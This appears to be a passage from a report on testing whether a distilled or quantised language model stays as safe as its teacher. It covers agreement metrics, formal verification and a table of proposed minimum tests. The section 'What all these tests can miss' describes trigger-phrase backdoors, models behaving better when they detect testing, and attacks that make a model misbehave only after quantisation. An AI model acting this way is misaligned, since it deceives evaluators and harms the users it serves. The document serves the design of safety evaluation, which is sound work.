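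Their preferred method gives each model a capability level in each of four broad cognitive domains. A companion report from the Joint Research Centre (2025) suggests obtaining these levels by rating the difficulty of each test question, which shows the difficulty at which a model begins to fail. The distance between two models is the sum of the differences between their levels. If the original has levels of 4, 3, 5 and 3, and the modified version has 3, 3, 4 and 3, the distance is 2.

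Pacchiardi and colleagues chose a sum because successive changes in the same direction add up. If five generations of students each lose 0.4 in one domain, the last is at a distance of 2 from the first model, the same as if a single student had lost 2 at once. A regulator that measured from the first model would therefore notice gradual drift.

Their alternative works on individual answers. Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, or CAPA, measures how much more often two models agree than unrelated models with the same accuracy would:

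```
CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
```

Two unrelated models that each score 90% on questions with four options would agree about 81% of the time. CAPA adjusts for this chance agreement. For two models with these scores, it is 1 if they make the same mistakes, 0.73 if they fail the same questions but choose the same wrong answer only half the time, and slightly below zero if they never fail the same question. The full version uses the models' probabilities for each option, and a simpler one uses only their answers.

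Both methods are expensive to run on every modified model, so the study also considers estimating the change from the money, computing power or data used in the modification. That would require experiments on how well each quantity predicts a change in behaviour. The European Commission (2025) says the research informed its guidelines on general-purpose models, but the guidelines set no limit on behavioural change.

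The study sets no limit either, because Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the choice of limit a matter of policy. It also leaves propensities for future work. A student that kept every skill and lost every refusal would have a distance of zero on the preferred measure, so the current framework can't support a claim about safety.

Like the Commission's guidelines, it compares a modified model with the one whose weights the company changed, which may not be the teacher. A developer could apply the same measures to a student and its teacher, but the results would not answer the legal question.

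### Formal equivalence checking

All of these tests use a sample of inputs, whereas formal equivalence checking tries to prove that two networks behave alike on every input within a defined range. The developer supplies both sets of weights and the range of inputs. A program then tries to prove either that the outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance or that both networks always choose the same answer. It returns a proof, an input on which the networks disagree, or no result if it runs out of time.

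Suppose one tiny network multiplies its input, which can be anything from 0 to 1, by 0.73, and a quantised copy multiplies it by 0.7. If the program analyses each network separately, it can establish only that one output lies between 0 and 0.73 and the other between 0 and 0.7, which leaves room for a difference of up to 0.73. If it analyses both networks together, it can establish that the difference is always 0.03 times the input and so can't exceed 0.03.

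This joint approach is called differential verification. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) describes a faster and more precise form for two networks with a similar structure, using compressed networks as the main example. VeryDiff, a later program described in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), proved far more cases than an older general-purpose verifier on one set of pruned digit classifiers. In proof transfer, a related idea, a program saves the steps of a proof about the original network and checks whether they also hold for a slightly altered version.

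These are small networks of units that each either pass a signal on or output zero. A hundred such units can have about 10^30 combinations of on and off. Verification programs use approximations to avoid checking every combination, but the approximations become looser with every layer. A large language model has billions of weights and includes operations that are harder to bound than these units.

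The range of inputs is also a problem. For an image, a developer can ask for a proof that covers every small change in brightness. Text has no obvious equivalent, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't help much with a distilled student, because its outputs differ from the teacher's and the program would find a disagreement almost at once. The developer needs to know whether the disagreements are harmful, and nobody has a mathematical definition of harmful disagreement that the program could use.

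A proof might be practical for a small classifier, like the hypothetical one that detects collapsed lungs, if the second version is a quantised copy of the first. Equivalence would be much harder to prove for a student with a different design, because the program could no longer match the two networks layer by layer.

### What all these tests can miss

A proof covers rare behaviour within its range, but tests on samples usually don't. A student that misbehaves only when a request contains a certain phrase could pass a test of 30,000 random requests. Inferring a low failure rate from 30,000 clean results assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, but someone who knows the phrase will use it every time.

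The same assumption fails when a product reaches users the testers didn't have in mind. Kadadekar's safety tests used only single requests in English and left out attempts to extract private data. For example, an English-only comparison would have been too favourable to the Qwen model distilled from o1-mini.

Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave better because of it. If the student and the teacher both do this, they will appear equally safe in the comparison, however they behave in ordinary use. If only the teacher does, the student may look worse even if the two behave the same in ordinary use. Tests that resemble real work reduce the problem, but a developer can't be sure that they eliminate it.

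Using a fixed list of attacks also weakens comparisons of safeguards, because a real attacker who fails will change the wording and try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. An old list may also be misleading about the student, because testers wrote it to defeat the teacher and the student may have different weak points.

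Finally, the tests apply only to the version the developer tested. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites attacks in which someone prepares a model to behave well at full precision and badly after quantisation. A student that passes every comparison could become unsafe when a customer quantises it to fit on a laptop.

### A minimum set of tests for a student

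The list of tests below combines requirements and methods from existing sources with inferences from the experiments on student models. No regulator or researcher has published a complete list for distilled models.

| Test | What the student has to show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in each dangerous field, using as much computation as a determined user could obtain | Scores no higher than the reviewed model's, within a negligible margin | The score condition comes from the EU Code. The amount of computation is an inference from OpenAI's cyber study. |
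| The same harmful requests for both models, in every language the product supports | An increase in harmful compliance below a margin fixed in advance | Singh recommends the margin and the paired test for compressed models. Using them for refusals is an inference. |
| The student's own harmful compliance rate | A rate below a fixed ceiling, however bad the teacher's is | Inference from the students of DeepSeek-R1 |
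| Human review of requests that the teacher refused and the student fulfilled | No serious new kind of harm | The measure comes from *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. The human review is an inference. |
| Ambiguous tasks with real tools and customers' system prompts | No new harmful habits | Inference from the experiments on file deletion and hidden preferences |
| Attacks by testers who adapt to the student and its own filters | Resistance that is adequate for the planned release | Inference |
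| Refusal tests on each quantised version that the developer releases | The same results as for the full version, within the margin | Kadadekar recommends direct safety tests after quantisation. The margin is an inference. |

The list leaves out KL divergence and two-sample tests because a good student can fail both. It also leaves out formal proofs, which aren't available for language models. A developer with a very restricted product could justify a shorter list. A developer that publishes the weights would need to add tests of how easily fine-tuning removes the refusals.

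The teacher's individual answers are the most useful part of its review. If the developer has kept them, along with the exact prompts and settings, it can run the paired comparison without testing the teacher again, which it couldn't do with only a published average.

It makes sense to begin with the refusal test, since a bad student fails it quickly. Alder's hypothetical student fulfilled 9% of harmful cyber requests, while its teacher fulfilled 2%. With only 200 requests for each model, Alder could be confident that the increase was more than 3 percentage points. It could then repeat the safety training before paying for human testers.
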